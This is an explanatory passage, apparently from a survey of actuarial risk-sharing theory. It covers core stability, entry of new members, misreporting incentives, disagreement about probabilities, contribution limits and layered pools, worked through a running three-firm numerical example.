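On fair terms, the members of G together bear a certainty-equivalent cost of E[X_G] + T_G V/(2T²). They have no reason to leave if the ratio of the standard deviation of their total loss to their total risk tolerance is at least as high as the pool's.

Suppose every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.1. B and C are each better off in the pool than alone, C by 0.04 million. Together they pay 8.576 million in the pool, but they would pay only 8.55 million as a pair. Both would be better off in a pool of two, even if that pool also used fair terms. B and C would leave together once the correlation exceeded about 0.043, whereas C would leave on its own only if it exceeded 1/6.

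A would lose the most, since its cost would rise from 4.144 million to 5 million. It could easily pay B and C the 0.026 million needed to keep them in the group, but fair terms don't allow this payment.

### Does every pool have a core?

In many games the core is empty, so some subgroup always has a reason to leave. Baton and Lemaire (1981), in *The Core of a Reinsurance Market*, proved that the core is not empty when companies have exponential utility and independent claims. They described the core as a set of limits on side payments. The members of any subgroup together pay no more than the full pool saves them in exponential premiums compared with a pool of their own.

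Their example has three companies with risk tolerances of 3.33, 1.67 and 10. Each faces gamma-distributed claims with a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.25. In the core, the first company pays between 0.388 and 0.610, the second pays between 0.818 and 1.469, and the third receives between 1.220 and 1.448. On a graph of the first two companies' side payments, the core covers only about 8% of the area in which no single company loses.

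Blier-Wong and Lauzier extend the result to any dependence between the losses and to all convex risk measures. Under these measures, an average of two payments costs no more than the average of their costs, and adding a fixed amount to a payment raises its cost by the same amount. Examples include the certainty-equivalent cost under exponential utility and the average loss in the worst outcomes.

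The proof uses the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, under which a core exists if the agents cannot lower their total cost by dividing their time between subgroups. For example, each of the three firms could spend half its time in each of its two possible pairs. With independent losses, the pairs cost 8.8, 8.571 and 8.5 million, so this arrangement would cost half their sum, 12.94 million, which is more than the 12.6 million for the full pool.

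The full pool always does at least as well, because it can copy any such schedule. Each agent pays the average of what it would have paid in its subgroups, weighted by the time it spends in each. These averages add up to the total loss, and by convexity they cost no more than the schedule. The same argument applies within any subgroup, so every subgroup has a core of its own.

### Admitting a new member

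A new member can never lower the pooling gain, but it can make some existing members worse off. Anthropelos and colleagues distinguish two ways members can agree to expand the pool. Strong consensus means that the candidate and all the existing members gain, which suits a club where each of them can veto the expansion. Weak consensus means only that no existing member would rather leave than stay in the larger pool, which suits a club that must admit everybody but lets members resign.

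Suppose firm D, with a tolerance of 1 and an independent loss, applies to join A, B and C. The table shows the incumbents' gains compared with standing alone.

| | Without D | D's standard deviation is 2 | D's standard deviation is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fair terms | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.826 |
| B, fair terms | 0.487 | 0.468 | 0.406 |
| C, fair terms | 0.100 | 0.069 | −0.034 |
| A, equilibrium terms | 0.720 | 0.769 | 0.810 |
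| B, equilibrium terms | 0.447 | 0.501 | 0.563 |
| C, equilibrium terms | 0.300 | 0.367 | 0.470 |

If D joins on fair terms with a standard deviation of 2, the pool's ratio of standard deviation to tolerance rises from 0.346 to 0.364, so every incumbent is worse off. The pooling gain rises by 1.873 million, but D receives 1.934 million. All three incumbents still prefer the pool to standing alone, so there is weak consensus, but there is no strong consensus. D would need a tolerance of at least 1.55 to win the vote. If D's standard deviation is 3, C leaves.

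All the incumbents welcome D on equilibrium terms, and they prefer the riskier version of D. D pays the market price for the risk it brings, and the incumbents profit from insuring it. Anthropelos and colleagues conclude that existing members accept very risky candidates only under this kind of pricing, while pricing risks at their expected values keeps such candidates out.

Anthropelos and colleagues consider an outside reinsurer that covers the total loss above a fixed level. On fair terms, the reinsurance does not change whether the incumbents accept a candidate. On equilibrium terms, it makes them less likely to accept a risky one, because they must share with the reinsurer the profit from insuring that candidate.

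### Entry that never hurts an incumbent

A newcomer who joins on equilibrium terms can leave an existing member worse off. If the candidate is an investor with a tolerance of 10 and no loss, A's gain rises from 0.72 to 0.83 million and B's from 0.447 to 0.512 million, but C's falls from 0.30 to 0.275 million. C earns money by bearing other firms' risk, and the investor competes with it.

Blier-Wong and Lauzier look for rules under which no incumbent ever loses when a group grows, whichever group it starts from. Any efficient rule with this property is automatically in the core, because the members of each subgroup gain at least as much in the full pool as they would on their own. With exponential utility and jointly Gaussian losses, the conditions are:

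- Fair terms have the property if the ratio of standard deviation to tolerance never rises as a group grows. The original three firms already violate this. C's ratio alone is 0.4, but A and C together have a ratio of 0.404, so C would not want to pool with A if B were absent.
- Equilibrium terms have the property if Var(X_i − (τ_i/T_G) X_G) never falls for any incumbent i as G grows. This is the variance of the risk that the incumbent trades away. The three firms with independent losses meet the condition, but the investor lowers C's variance from 3 to 2.75.

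If the agents are interchangeable, with the same risk tolerance and the same pattern of dependence between their losses, the two sets of terms are identical and nobody loses when a new member joins.

Blier-Wong and Lauzier also propose a third rule, which splits the pool's cost, including the risk premium, in fixed proportions. No incumbent loses if the cost per unit of weight does not rise when a member joins. With equal weights, each of the three firms would bear a cost of 4.20 million. This falls to 4.18 million if D joins with a standard deviation of 2, but rises to 4.24 million if D's standard deviation is 3, in which case the incumbents object.

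A pool can apply any of the three rules without knowing who might join later, so it could write any of them into its founding contract. But none of them protects existing members in every case, and neither does the Shapley value or the nucleolus.

One of Blier-Wong and Lauzier's examples shows why it is difficult to protect existing members when someone new joins. Agents 1 and 2 each lose 1 if two coins both land heads, and agent 3 loses 1 if the coins differ. Everyone measures risk by the average loss in the worst half of outcomes. Agents 1 and 3 can lower their combined risk by 0.5 if they pool their losses, and the Shapley value gives each of them 0.25 of that saving. When agent 2 joins, the total saving stays at 0.5, but agent 2 can now take agent 1's place in pooling with agent 3. Agent 1's Shapley value therefore falls to 0.083, and its nucleolus share falls to zero.

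### Misreporting risk tolerance

So far everyone has known everyone else's tolerance. Suppose instead that each firm reports its own tolerance, and the pool uses these reports to set the quota shares and side payments.

On fair terms, an agent with share a bears a cost of μ_i + a²V/(2τ_i), which is lowest when a is zero. Every agent therefore wants to report almost no risk tolerance. With independent losses, C could raise its gain from 0.10 million to nearly 0.40 million by leaving the risk to A and B. A and B have the same incentive, so each firm would try to report less tolerance than the others. If the pool set a minimum tolerance that firms could report, all three would report it and split the total equally, which would raise their combined risk premium by about 15%.

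On equilibrium terms, an agent that reports less tolerance takes less risk but also earns less for bearing it. Suppose that the others are truthful and agent i reports t. Its share is a = t/(T − τ_i + t), and the reported total tolerance is (T − τ_i)/(1 − a). Putting these into the formula for the side payment gives a cost of

μ_i + (1 − a)[Cov(X_i, S) − aV]/(T − τ_i) + a²V/(2τ_i).

Setting the derivative with respect to a equal to zero gives the best share:

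a = (1 + Cov(X_i, S)/V) τ_i/(T + τ_i).

This equals the true quota share, τ_i/T, only if the agent's loss contributes that fraction of the pool's variance. An agent that contributes more is a net buyer of insurance, so it exaggerates its tolerance, because a higher total reported tolerance lowers the price of risk. An agent that contributes less is a net seller and understates its tolerance to raise the price.

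With independent losses, each firm contributes a third of the variance, so A and B are buyers and C is a seller. The last two columns compare the firms' gains when all report truthfully with their gains when each gives its best reply to the others' false reports.

| | True tolerance | Best report if others are truthful | Report if all misreport | Gain if all are truthful | Gain if all misreport |
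|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.29 | 2.25 | 0.720 | 0.708 |
| B | 3 | 3.11 | 3.04 | 0.447 | 0.445 |
| C | 5 | 4.00 | 4.09 | 0.300 | 0.303 |

False reports by all three firms waste only about 11,000, less than 1% of the pooling gain. The incentive to misreport is also weaker in larger pools, where no single report moves the price much. With ten firms of each type, a firm like C would report 4.92 if the others were truthful.

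### Misreporting losses

An agent can do better by misreporting its loss. Let N be the risk that agent i passes to the others, net of what it takes from them, and let R be the sum of their losses. The others end up bearing R + N with a combined tolerance of T − τ_i, so agent i pays a loading of Cov(N, R + N)/(T − τ_i) to trade N. If the reports must leave everything jointly Gaussian, the best trade is

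N = [(T − τ_i) X_i − τ_i R]/(T + τ_i).

For an agent that took prices as given, the same expression with T in the denominator would give the chosen trade. A strategic agent therefore multiplies this trade by T/(T + τ_i). C trades two-thirds as much as it would if it took prices as given, which raises its gain from 0.30 to 0.40 million. It does this by reporting two-thirds of its real loss plus one-third of A's and B's, as if it were already exposed to their risks.

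In *The Effect of Market Power on Risk-Sharing*, Anthropelos finds that the contracts are inefficient when agents choose strategically what to submit for sharing. In *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games*, Anthropelos and Kardaras (2017) study a more general game, in which the agents choose among all contracts and prices consistent with optimal sharing rules. An equilibrium exists for any number of agents and is unique for two. Anthropelos and Kardaras show that in equilibrium the agents misstate their beliefs about the outcomes, and the contracts limit how much can change hands. An efficient quota share of a Gaussian total has no such limit, so some of the gain from sharing is lost.

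Extremely risk-tolerant agents nevertheless profit more from this equilibrium than from a competitive market. *Effective risk aversion in thin risk-sharing markets* (Anthropelos, Kardaras and Vichos, 2020) similarly finds that strategic behaviour in markets with few traders is inefficient overall, but benefits traders who are risk-tolerant enough or who start with a large enough exposure to the traded securities. C's small profit in the table of tolerance reports fits this pattern.

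### A reinsurer that sets the price

*Pareto and Bowley Reinsurance Games in Peer-to-Peer Insurance* (Boonen, Ng and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a pool to deal with a reinsurer. If the pool and the reinsurer design the contract together, the core is nonempty, even though the members could share risk without the reinsurer. If the reinsurer sets its loadings first and the pool then decides how much reinsurance to buy, the contract is never jointly Pareto optimal.

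As a simplified example, suppose that the losses of A, B and C are independent and that the reinsurer has a tolerance of 10. Like the investor with that tolerance, it should take half of the total loss, which lowers the combined risk premium to 0.3 million. If the reinsurer sets the price, it charges more and sells cover for only a third of the total loss, leaving a combined premium of 0.333 million. It gains 0.2 million, compared with 0.15 million in a competitive market, while the firms' saving falls from 0.15 million to 0.067 million.

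### Price and choose

Agents who act strategically can still reach an efficient division under suitable rules. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (Ogaku, 2025) adapts a procedure that Echenique and Núñez proposed in 2025. One agent sets a price for every division on a menu, and the other chooses a division and pays its price. Prices may be negative, but they must average zero over the menu.

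In the earlier example, two agents with tolerance 2 each lose 0 or 4 million on a coin toss. If the menu has three divisions, in which agent 2 pays all, half or none of the total, agent 2's certainty-equivalent costs are 5.74, 2.48 and 0 million, which average 2.74 million. Agent 1 does best by setting prices that make agent 2 indifferent.

| Agent 2's share of the total | Price agent 2 pays | Agent 2's cost, with price | Agent 1's cost, with price |
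|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.00 | 2.74 | 3.00 |
| Half | 0.26 | 2.74 | 2.22 |
| None | 2.74 | 2.74 | 3.00 |

Agent 2's cost is the same in every row, so agent 1 receives all the savings from an efficient choice and wants agent 2 to choose an even split. Agent 2 is indifferent, but if it were going to choose something else, agent 1 could change the prices slightly so that agent 2 strictly preferred the even split. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally at every stage, therefore leads to the efficient division.

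With more agents, each posts prices in turn and the last one chooses. Ogaku proves that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient, and that every efficient division on the menu is the outcome of some equilibrium. This holds for infinite menus under a technical condition, roughly that small changes in a division have only small effects on the agents' valuations.

The first mover takes the whole surplus above the others' average positions. The agents can make the result fairer by bidding for the right to go first, which divides the surplus equally. In the example, each agent's cost would then be 2.48 million.

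The procedure requires bounded losses, which rules out Gaussian ones, and ordinary exponential utility works only on a more restricted menu, such as one made up of quota shares. The agents must also commit to the procedure in advance. Agent 2 is guaranteed its average over the menu, which may be worse than standing alone. If the menu contained only the divisions in which agent 2 pays all or half, its cost would be 4.11 million, compared with 2.87 million without any agreement.

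Above all, the agents must know one another's preferences. Agent 1 can calculate the right prices only if it knows what every division would cost agent 2. The procedure therefore suits partners who know each other well but have no outside authority to choose a division for them. It gives a firm like C no reason to reveal a risk tolerance that the others cannot observe.

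## Disagreement about probabilities and limits on payments

The firms' 20, 30 and 50 per cent shares depend on everyone assigning the same probabilities to the outcomes and on each firm being able to pay or receive any amount. The best shares depend on who expects what if the firms disagree about the probabilities, and they change with the size of the total loss if payments are limited.

### Borch's condition with different beliefs

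Let f_i be the probability density that agent i assigns to the outcomes. In the proof that Borch's condition is necessary, two agents swapped payments between outcomes, and the probabilities cancelled because both agents used the same ones. If their probabilities differ, each agent's marginal utility has to carry its own density:

λ_i f_i u_i′(w_i − Y_i) = J in every outcome.

The agents must at least agree on which outcomes are possible. An agent who thought an outcome impossible would promise to pay any amount if it happened.

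With exponential utility the condition becomes g_i f_i exp(Y_i/τ_i) = J, where g_i collects the same constants as before. Taking logarithms and adding up over the agents, as in the original derivation, gives

Y_i = (τ_i/T) S + τ_i [Σ_j (τ_j/T) ln f_j − ln f_i] + k_i.

The new term is negative in outcomes that agent i thinks more likely than the others do on average, so the agent pays less in those outcomes and more in the ones it thinks less likely than they do.

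Agents who disagree about probabilities would trade even if they had no losses to share. Suppose two agents have tolerance 2, and one gives a coin a 60% probability of landing heads while the other gives it 40%. Under the formula, the first agent receives 0.41 from the second on heads and pays 0.41 on tails, and each considers the bet worth 0.04.

Anthropelos and Kardaras combine each agent's loss and belief into a single adjusted belief. With exponential utility, an agent with a loss X_i values any further payment as if it had no loss but a more pessimistic belief, proportional to f_i exp(X_i/τ_i). In equilibrium, the agent's gain from trade is τ_i times the relative entropy of the market's pricing distribution with respect to this adjusted belief (a measure of the distance between the two distributions). For jointly Gaussian losses and a common f, this is the earlier formula (τ_i/2) Var(X_i/τ_i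 − S/T). The agents have a reason to trade unless all their adjusted beliefs are the same.

### The group's belief

In 1968 Robert Wilson asked when a group that shares risk efficiently makes decisions like a single person, with one utility function and, as Ogaku puts it, one "surrogate" probability assessment. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, explain his answer: J must be the product of a factor that depends only on the group's total and a factor that depends only on the state of the world. Exponential agents always meet this condition, because

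J = constant × exp(S/T) × Π f_j^(τ_j/T).

The middle factor is the marginal utility of one agent with tolerance T. The last factor, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, is the group's belief. It is the geometric mean of the members' densities, weighted by risk tolerance, so the members who bear most of the risk have the most influence. Side payments do not affect the group's belief.

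Two agents with logarithmic utility act on an arithmetic average of their beliefs, but the weights depend on the Pareto weights, so bargaining over money also changes the group's belief. Amershi and Stoeckenius give an example of a pair, one with logarithmic utility and the other with square-root utility, that no single belief represents. They also correct part of Wilson's theorem, which held that members with different beliefs can act as one person only if, in each state, their shares are linear in the total. In their counterexample, a square-root agent joins two logarithmic agents and has a belief equal to their average belief, so the three act as one person even though their sharing rule is nonlinear.

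### Gaussian beliefs

Suppose the firms agree that the total loss is Gaussian with variance V, and agree how any given total is likely to divide into individual losses, but firm i expects a total of m_i. Let m̄ be the average of these expectations, weighted by risk tolerance. The squared terms in the log densities cancel, so the rule is still linear, and firm i's share of the total is

τ_i/T + τ_i (m̄ − m_i)/V.

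Suppose V = 12, A and B expect a total loss of 12 million, and C expects 11 million. The group's belief is then Gaussian with a mean of 11.5 million and a variance of 12. A's share falls from 20% to 11.7% and B's from 30% to 17.5%, while C's rises from 50% to 70.8%. C thinks the others overestimate the losses, so it is glad to insure them at a price that reflects their higher estimate. If C expected 9.6 million, it would bear the entire loss, and if it expected less, A and B would receive money in bad years.

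Disagreement can also make payments depend on individual losses, not just their total. Suppose C agrees with the others about B's and C's losses but expects A to lose 3 million instead of 4 million. The firms then split B's and C's losses 20/30/50 as usual, but C takes 112.5% of A's loss. A and B each profit when A's loss is higher, so A would have little reason to prevent that loss.

If the firms disagree about the variance, the squared terms no longer cancel. Let v_i be firm i's variance and p̄ the tolerance-weighted average of 1/v_j. The rule then contains the term

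(τ_i/2)(1/v_i − p̄) S².

Suppose everyone expects a total loss S of 12 million, but A and B use a variance of 12 and C uses 16. C pays 0.5S − 0.026(S − 12)² plus a constant. If the total is 6 million above or below 12 million, C pays 0.94 million less than under a linear rule with the same constant, because C thought such totals more likely than A and B did. Once the total passes 21.6 million, C's payment falls as the total rises. Liebrich (2022), in *Risk Sharing under Heterogeneous Beliefs without Convexity*, likewise notes that optimal payments usually do not all rise together when agents use different probabilities.

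Firms could rule out such contracts by allowing only fixed fractions of the total. If they agree on the mean, the best fractions are proportional to τ_i/v_i, which gives 22.9% to A, 34.3% to B and 42.9% to C. *Extremal Mean-Variance Functionals over Wasserstein Balls* (2026) studies such proportional sharing for agents who also allow for errors in their own distributions.

### The betting objection

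Two different probability assessments cannot both be correct, so at least one party to such a contract is wrong. The next table shows what this error costs the three firms on equilibrium terms, in millions. The three losses are independent, each with a variance of 4, and C's expectation is lower by the same amount for each loss.

| | Gain if all agree | Gain each firm expects when C disagrees | Gain if A and B are right | Gain if C is right |
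|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Total | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

Each firm thinks the disagreement has made it better off. But whoever is right, the firms gain 0.10 million less in total than under the ordinary shares, because C carries too much of the risk. The money C expects to win from the others is a transfer, so it does not add to the total.

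Under the usual definition of Pareto optimality, the 11.7/17.5/70.8 division is still optimal, because that definition measures each firm's expected utility by the firm's own beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that this kind of agreement should carry no weight. In their example, two gentlemen consider a duel. Each would lose five times as much by dying as he would gain by winning, so both prefer to fight only if each thinks he has more than a five-in-six chance of winning. Their unanimity is "spurious" because their opposite tastes and contradictory beliefs cancel out. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces a series of impossibility results about combining people's preferences to this spurious unanimity.

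Gilboa and colleagues therefore require society to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. From this weaker condition they prove that society's utility function and belief must be linear combinations of the individuals' utility functions and beliefs, respectively. This arithmetic average of beliefs differs from Wilson's geometric mean. If C's belief and the one shared by A and B have equal weight, both methods give a mean of 11.5 million. The variance is 12 under the geometric mean but 12.25 under the arithmetic average, which includes the disagreement as a further source of uncertainty.

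Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, start from a bet between Wilson and the economist Joseph Stiglitz about whether a pillow had a natural or an artificial filling. Each was 90% sure he was right. The loser would pay the winner $100, but they had to cut the pillow open to settle the bet, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to make $35, although together they were certain to lose $50.

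Brunnermeier and colleagues call a division inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the agents' beliefs, with the same average applied to everyone. By Borch's theorem, the optimal quota shares for exponential agents are τ_i/T under any common belief, so every other division is inefficient by this criterion. An observer can therefore identify an inefficient division without knowing which firm's beliefs are right.

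The test overrides the agents' own judgement. Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that this is paternalistic, and they would use the test only where there is evidence that beliefs are distorted. The test also leaves some choices unranked. For example, if one bettor thought the pillow was poisonous and dangerous to the public, cutting it open would be worthwhile under his belief but not under the other bettor's.

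A contract that includes a bet can still be better than no contract. Brunnermeier and colleagues show that this depends on how much risk the parties can hedge compared with how much they disagree. For the three firms, if C expects the total to be d million below the 12 million the others expect, the bet raises the joint risk premium by 0.104d² million. C would have to expect a total of about 8.2 million before this increase cancelled the 1.47 million gained from pooling.

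*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a milder test. Everyone must still prefer the trade under their own beliefs, and there must also be some single belief under which everyone gains. The firms' contract passes when the alternative is no agreement, since all three gain if the expected total is 12 million. Moving from the ordinary shares to the new ones fails, but so does moving back, because the firms do not want to. The test therefore cannot rank the two.

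One defense of such trades is that disagreement need not be a mistake. Liebrich points out that agents may have different information or use different internal models, and an insurer with a better flood model should probably insure more flood risk. But C would sign the same contract whether its model was better or merely optimistic. The firms can avoid most of the problem by keeping the 20/30/50 shares and letting their disagreement affect only the side payments. They would then expect to gain 1.63 million instead of 1.74 million, and would actually gain 1.47 million.

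### Combining several models

A single company may face the same disagreement internally. Kroell, Jaimungal and Pesenti (2026), in *Model Combination in Risk Sharing under Ambiguity*, consider an insurer with several models of its losses, such as one fitted to past claims and others that represent adverse climate scenarios. The insurer does not know which model is right. It judges each contract by the least favourable probability distribution, after adding a penalty for distance from the models. With wealth X, models P_k and weights π_k that add up to one, the value of a contract is

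min over Q of E_Q[X] + (1/2θ) Σ π_k χ²(Q‖P_k),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the expected squared density ratio minus one. A larger θ makes it cheaper to depart from the models, so the insurer is more cautious.

The choice of distance determines how the models combine. The distribution with the smallest weighted relative entropy from the members' beliefs is their geometric mean, so Wilson's group belief is the closest compromise by that measure. Kroell and colleagues show that their chi-squared problem is equivalent to using one composite model, which in a one-period version is the weighted harmonic mean of the densities. The choice matters most for disasters. If one model gives an outcome a density of 0.1 and another gives it 0.001, then with equal weights and before rescaling, the arithmetic mean is about 0.05, the geometric mean 0.01 and the harmonic mean about 0.002. A single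 model that gives a climate scenario a very low density can therefore remove most of that scenario's weight in the composite, and the insurer has to rely on the worst-case adjustment to restore it.

Kroell and colleagues find the best contract in continuous time when the counterparty charges a fixed loading under its own model. The insurer's final wealth is linear in the ratios of the densities, whereas the payments between agents with exponential utility depend on the logarithms of those ratios. The solution requires the insurer's models not to differ too much from the counterparty's.

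### Limits on what an agent will contribute

Even when everyone agrees on the probabilities, a firm may refuse the payments that the linear rule requires. Gerber extended Borch's theorem in 1978 to companies that will pay no more than a fixed amount c_i towards the others' losses, so that

Y_i ≤ X_i + c_i.

In each outcome, let M be the highest weighted marginal utility among the agents. A division that respects the limits is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some positive weights, every agent whose weighted marginal utility is below M in an outcome pays its limit in that outcome. Shifting some of the payment to such an agent from an agent at M would raise the weighted sum of expected utilities, but the limit prevents it. If every c_i is infinite, all weighted marginal utilities must be equal in each outcome, which is Borch's condition.

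Gerber also gives a procedure for finding the payments. It starts by ignoring the limits, then holds any agent who would exceed its limit at that limit, divides what remains among the others, and repeats until nobody exceeds a limit. Suppose the three firms use the Pareto weights for actuarially fair terms, and C will contribute at most 3 million beyond its own loss. If A loses 14 million, B loses 4 million and C loses 2 million, the linear rule charges them 5.6, 6.4 and 8 million. C's limit caps its payment at 5 million, so A and B split the missing 3 million in proportion to their tolerances and pay 6.8 and 8.2 million.

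If C had suffered the loss of 14 million and A the loss of 2 million, the total would be the same, but C's limit would not bind and A would pay only 5.6 million. Payments therefore depend on who incurred the losses, so the agreement is no longer a simple pool.

Stop-loss cover is a special case. Suppose a risk-neutral reinsurer insures a risk-averse company that will pay at most P beyond its own loss. The company would pay a constant amount in every outcome if there were no limit. Under the limit, it pays P plus its own loss up to some deductible, and the reinsurer covers the rest. Gerber credits this result to Arrow.

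### Sharing in layers

Payments can also be restricted so that no company receives money. On fair terms, A pays C 1.6 million and B pays C 0.4 million even if nobody loses anything. Buhlmann and Jewell considered this a disadvantage of Borch's formulation. They studied companies whose losses are never negative and required Y_i ≥ 0. Borch's condition then holds among the companies that pay something, and a company pays nothing if its weighted marginal utility at zero is at least J.

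As the total loss grows, J rises and the companies join one at a time. With exponential utility, the companies that have joined split each further unit of loss in proportion to their risk tolerances. The table applies this to the three firms, again with the Pareto weights for fair terms.

| Total loss | Linear rule (A, B, C) | No firm may receive money (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6, 0.4, −2.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
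| 2 | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 | 1.6, 0.4, 0 |
| 4 | 2.4, 1.6, 0 | 2.4, 1.6, 0 |
| 12 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 |

A bears the first 1.33 million alone, A and B split the next 2.67 million 40/60, and all three share anything above 4 million in the usual proportions. The two rules differ only when the total is below 4 million, which happens about 1% of the time, so the restriction hardly matters to these firms.

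It matters much more in Buhlmann and Jewell's own example of five companies, which have tolerances of 100, 50, 15, 5 and 1 and bring 30%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the expected claims, respectively. Under the linear rule on fair terms, the three least tolerant companies would pay the other two 37.7% of the expected total in a year without claims. The next table shows the fair division when no company may receive money, with total claims given as multiples of their expected value.

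| Total claims | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 5 | Tolerance 15 | Tolerance 50 | Tolerance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.06 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.06 to 0.28 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.28 to 0.71 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 71.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.71 to 0.95 | 1.4% | 7.0% | 21.1% | 70.4% | 0% |
| Above 0.95 | 0.6% | 2.9% | 8.8% | 29.2% | 58.5% |

The most risk-averse company bears the first losses alone. Claims exceed that first layer 88% of the time, so its payment for that layer is almost like a fixed fee. The most tolerant company pays nothing in about 74% of years, but it pays more than half of all losses above the last threshold, much as a reinsurer does.

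The companies join in order of their ratio of expected claims to risk tolerance, highest first. If the ratios are all equal, every threshold is zero and the companies use ordinary quota shares. If one company is far more risk-tolerant than the rest, its part approaches full stop-loss cover. Buhlmann and Jewell suggest that this explains why real insurers of different sizes often belong to interlocking pools, with the larger companies covering the higher layers.

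With this example's Pareto claims, every company's expected exponential disutility is infinite even with layering, because every company pays part of the top layer. A ceiling on claims would make it finite. If the ceiling were 100 times the expected total and each company brought the same proportion of expected claims, the highest threshold would fall only from 0.95 to 0.93.
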